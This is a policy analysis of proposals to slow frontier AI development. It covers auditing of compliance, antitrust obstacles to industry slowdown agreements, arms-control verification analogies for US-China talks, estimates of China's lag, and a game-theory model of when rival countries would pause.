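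If only one of the 100,000 jobs broke the rule, the evaluators would have a 0.6% chance of finding it, and that job might be the one that designed the next training run. They would have no chance if the company had kept the job out of the records. They should therefore focus on the most important projects and talk to employees in private, which METR has asked developers to allow.

Competitors need to know whether a company has kept its promise, but they don't need to see the evidence. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In principle, it could confirm to each that the other had observed a 90-day wait, without revealing what either was building. Its current tasks at OpenAI don't include such checks, and an industry-wide agreement would need evaluators with similar access at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

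### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

An agreement between rivals to slow down could be illegal even if it made everyone safer. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, which courts interpret as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. They treat price fixing, dividing up markets and bare agreements to limit output as illegal per se, without asking whether the agreement did more good than harm. They judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the damage.

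A joint speed limit can count as a restriction of output because it limits the quality or pace of what companies produce. Suppose three companies would each have improved their models by 30 points a year on the invented index, but agree to stop at 20. Customers would get worse models than they would have under competition, and none of the three would risk losing customers to a faster member of the group.

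A good motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from US antitrust law. In a 1978 case, engineers defended their professional association's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save any agreement that a court classifies as a bare restriction of output.

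According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow capabilities together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The research agreement is easier to defend in court, but it doesn't include the limit on development speed that supporters of pacing want.

European law is at least as direct. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows that the law covers agreements about the pace of engineering, although the carmakers held back a safeguard, whereas a pacing agreement would hold back the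 risky part of a product.

Article 101 permits some restrictive agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Companies could argue that safer AI is progress, but they would also have to show that the restriction was indispensable. Huijts thinks carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be lawful if they don't prevent other companies from entering the market or expanding.

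### Safe harbors and the requested waiver

American law already protects some cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government face lower damages if they lose a lawsuit. The Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so it could help companies run a joint safety laboratory but not agree to limit capabilities. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several antitrust experts pointed to an official statement that companies may share cybersecurity information.

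In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Both men could be right, since existing law may allow companies to discuss safety but not to agree on how fast they develop AI.

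By October the companies had gone further and approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already reacted in September, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because they are asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he had called competition between developers of language models "pretty ferocious"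 and had pointed to nearly weekly releases as evidence. A slowdown might reduce this competition, which he considered healthy.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a small group of companies with common commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The objection is strong against a private agreement, whose members could write the definitions to suit themselves and decide whom to admit. It is weaker against a law that imposes the same limit on everyone, since companies that obey it haven't agreed with each other to restrict anything.

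A company may also slow down alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day hold. But it takes some legal risk if it publicly offers to slow down further if its rivals do the same. The FTC has treated public invitations to rivals to raise prices as unlawful, though it is unclear whether the same reasoning would apply to an invitation to slow research. A waiver could remove that doubt. To answer Ferguson, the government could limit the waiver to a published text, invite smaller companies to comment, and let the waiver expire once Congress acts.

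### Missiles can be counted

Antitrust law doesn't restrict agreements between countries, but no court can force a great power to comply with one. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei's September essay envisions four levels of agreement with China. The first is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause. Amodei models the speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union.

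The SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the counting. The New Indian Express argues that nobody can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement this way, because a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

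The column also cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. SALT similarly froze the number of launchers but not warheads, and both countries responded by putting more warheads on each missile. A limit on computing power could fail in the same way as developers find more efficient methods.

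The objection is convincing for a limit on the rate of progress, and also for a waiting period, which is no easier to observe from space. It is less convincing for agreements about large data centers, which are visible and need a lot of electricity. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the size of training runs, so it doesn't require anyone to measure speed. But the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which proposes such a treaty, acknowledges that it would be hard to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work in another country. It also discusses punishments, from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure.

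Later arms treaties used resident inspectors as well as satellites. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors worked at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. They only had to check whether the missiles leaving the factories were of a forbidden type. To check a speed limit on AI, inspectors would have to go inside and read research records. Anthropic doesn't let METR see the architecture of its models, so it is very unlikely to open its records to inspectors chosen by Beijing.

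A more realistic version might use an evaluator that both governments trusted and that reported only whether a company had complied. But a country could still hide a project from the evaluator. Governments would also have to count chips and data centers, and accept that they might still miss a small or efficient project.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The talks so far have not come close to any such agreement. After President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue between the two governments. According to Axios, the American side calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

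In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for establishing the incident hotline and encouraging further cooperation. These steps are useful, but they don't limit how fast either country develops AI. Amodei wants to pursue talks with China while keeping export controls on chips, but those controls may make China less willing to agree to anything more.

### Would a domestic limit hand the lead to China?

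If an agreement with China is far off, the United States has to decide whether to slow down alone. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. It calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind others. Drafting includes distillation (training on the outputs of American models), buying data later for less, and using methods that American companies have already shown to work. Theft and smuggled chips may also help Chinese companies keep up.

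The estimate of the current gap relies mainly on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average. The estimate of the gap without drafting starts from the 13-month American lead that the Institute for Progress expects from computing power alone. Using evidence such as the distillation experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model, the institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to the seven months observed.

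The close match is less reassuring because Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add two months to the American lead, making it about nine months. If computing power alone should give American companies a 13-month lead, drafting reduces that lead by only four months. But if drafting reduces it by 6.5 months or more, as ChinaTalk suspects, Chinese companies would be at least 15 months behind without it. Nobody has observed Chinese AI development without American models to follow, so there isn't enough evidence to tell which estimate is right.

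This matters because the more Chinese companies depend on American work, the more an American slowdown will slow them too. Suppose American companies halve their rate of progress. If the lead is measured in months of progress at the old rate,

months until China catches up = lead ÷ (China's rate − American rate)

where both rates are fractions of the old rate.

| China's rate after the American slowdown | Starting from a 7-month lead | Starting from a 9-month lead |
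|---|---|---|
| 100% of the old rate | 14 months | 18 months |
| 75% | 28 months | 36 months |
| 60% | 70 months | 90 months |
| 50% | Never | Never |

People who fear that pacing would give China the lead usually assume something like the first row. ChinaTalk's argument supports one of the lower rows, though its evidence isn't precise enough to determine which. China's rate would probably also fall as the gap closed, because a company that has caught up no longer has a leader to follow.

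However, the American lead may be shorter than the seven-month average in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs code on its own. This skill probably matters most for recursive self-improvement. ChinaTalk thinks it is where Chinese companies have gained most from following American ones, and where they are closest to catching up. American companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see the edits and tests it carries out on their computers.

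Better protection against copying should widen the American lead if it keeps working, but it would also make Chinese companies less dependent on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. Amodei wants both pacing and a crackdown on distillation, which are compatible as long as the crackdown adds more to the lead than pacing takes away.

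ChinaTalk argues that limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research, would take away a chunk of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer would probably preserve the lead and might even widen it, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk also says American companies would lose some revenue, but Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily gain it.

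Release delays shrink the public lead even when the true gap stays the same. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead internally and release their models after two months, so their public lead is seven months. If they hold each model for another six months, their public lead falls to one month, unless Chinese companies slow down as well. Customers who want the best available model might switch, and politicians might conclude that China had caught up. Release delays also protect the true lead better than the other options do, but they do the least about the danger of recursive self-improvement because they don't slow it.

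A moderate domestic limit therefore wouldn't necessarily give China the lead. With a seven-month lead, the United States could halve its speed for a year without being overtaken, even if Chinese companies didn't slow down at all. But only about one month of that lead would remain, so staying ahead during a longer slowdown would depend on whether ChinaTalk is right about how much China's progress relies on following American companies.

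### When both sides would hold back

A preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute models the race between two players and asks when they would stop. As The New Indian Express describes it, the result depends on four parameters:

- the capability gap between the players,
- the size of the winner's advantage,
- the cost of losing control of AI, which may exceed the value of winning, and
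- uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all.

The model has four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both players pause. In Trust, both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will race. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In Preemption, both race.

A simplified example, with invented numbers and two equally capable countries, shows how the parameters interact. There is a 50% chance that the prize exists. If it does, the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100. If one or both countries race, there is a 20% chance of losing control, in which case each country loses 250. A country that races alone therefore has an expected result of 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.2 × 250 = −10. The table gives one country's expected result for each combination of choices.

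| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −90 |
| Race | −10 | −50 |

If the other country pauses, it is better to pause too. If the other country races, it is better to race, because losing the race adds to the danger of losing control. This is the Trust outcome. If x is the probability that the other country really pauses, pausing is the better choice when

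−90 × (1 − x) > −10x − 50 × (1 − x)

or x > 0.8. Each country has to be more than 80% confident that the other is keeping its promise, so good verification can make the difference between a pause and a race.

If the prize were worth 150 instead of 100, racing alone would bring a gain of 10, which is better than a joint pause. Each country would then race no matter what it expected the other to do, and inspectors couldn't help. Mutual restraint is rational in this example only if

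0.2 × cost of losing control > 0.8 × 0.5 × value of winning

and each side is confident enough that the other will comply. The New Indian Express therefore worries about statements such as Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins", which set the winner's advantage as high as it can go.

The column classifies Amodei's essay as a case of Subversion, because he assumes that China won't stop and wants export controls to keep it from catching up. According to the column, the preprint finds that Subversion ends when the laggard thinks a catastrophe would be worse, not when it has fewer chips.

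That finding may depend on how the preprint models the gap. Suppose the laggard in the example has a 50% chance of winning if it races while the leader pauses, and estimates the harm to itself from losing control at only 80. It can expect to gain 4 by racing. It would stop racing if it came to believe the harm was more than 100, but it would also stop if export controls reduced its chance of winning to less than 40%. So the finding is a good reason to inform China about the danger, but not a general argument against chip controls.

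The New Indian Express criticizes Amodei's essay for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. If beliefs about the danger matter as much as the preprint suggests, the new hotline could do more to make restraint possible than its modest purpose implies. But each government would have to believe the other's reports, and it may suspect that its rival is warning of danger mainly to slow it down.
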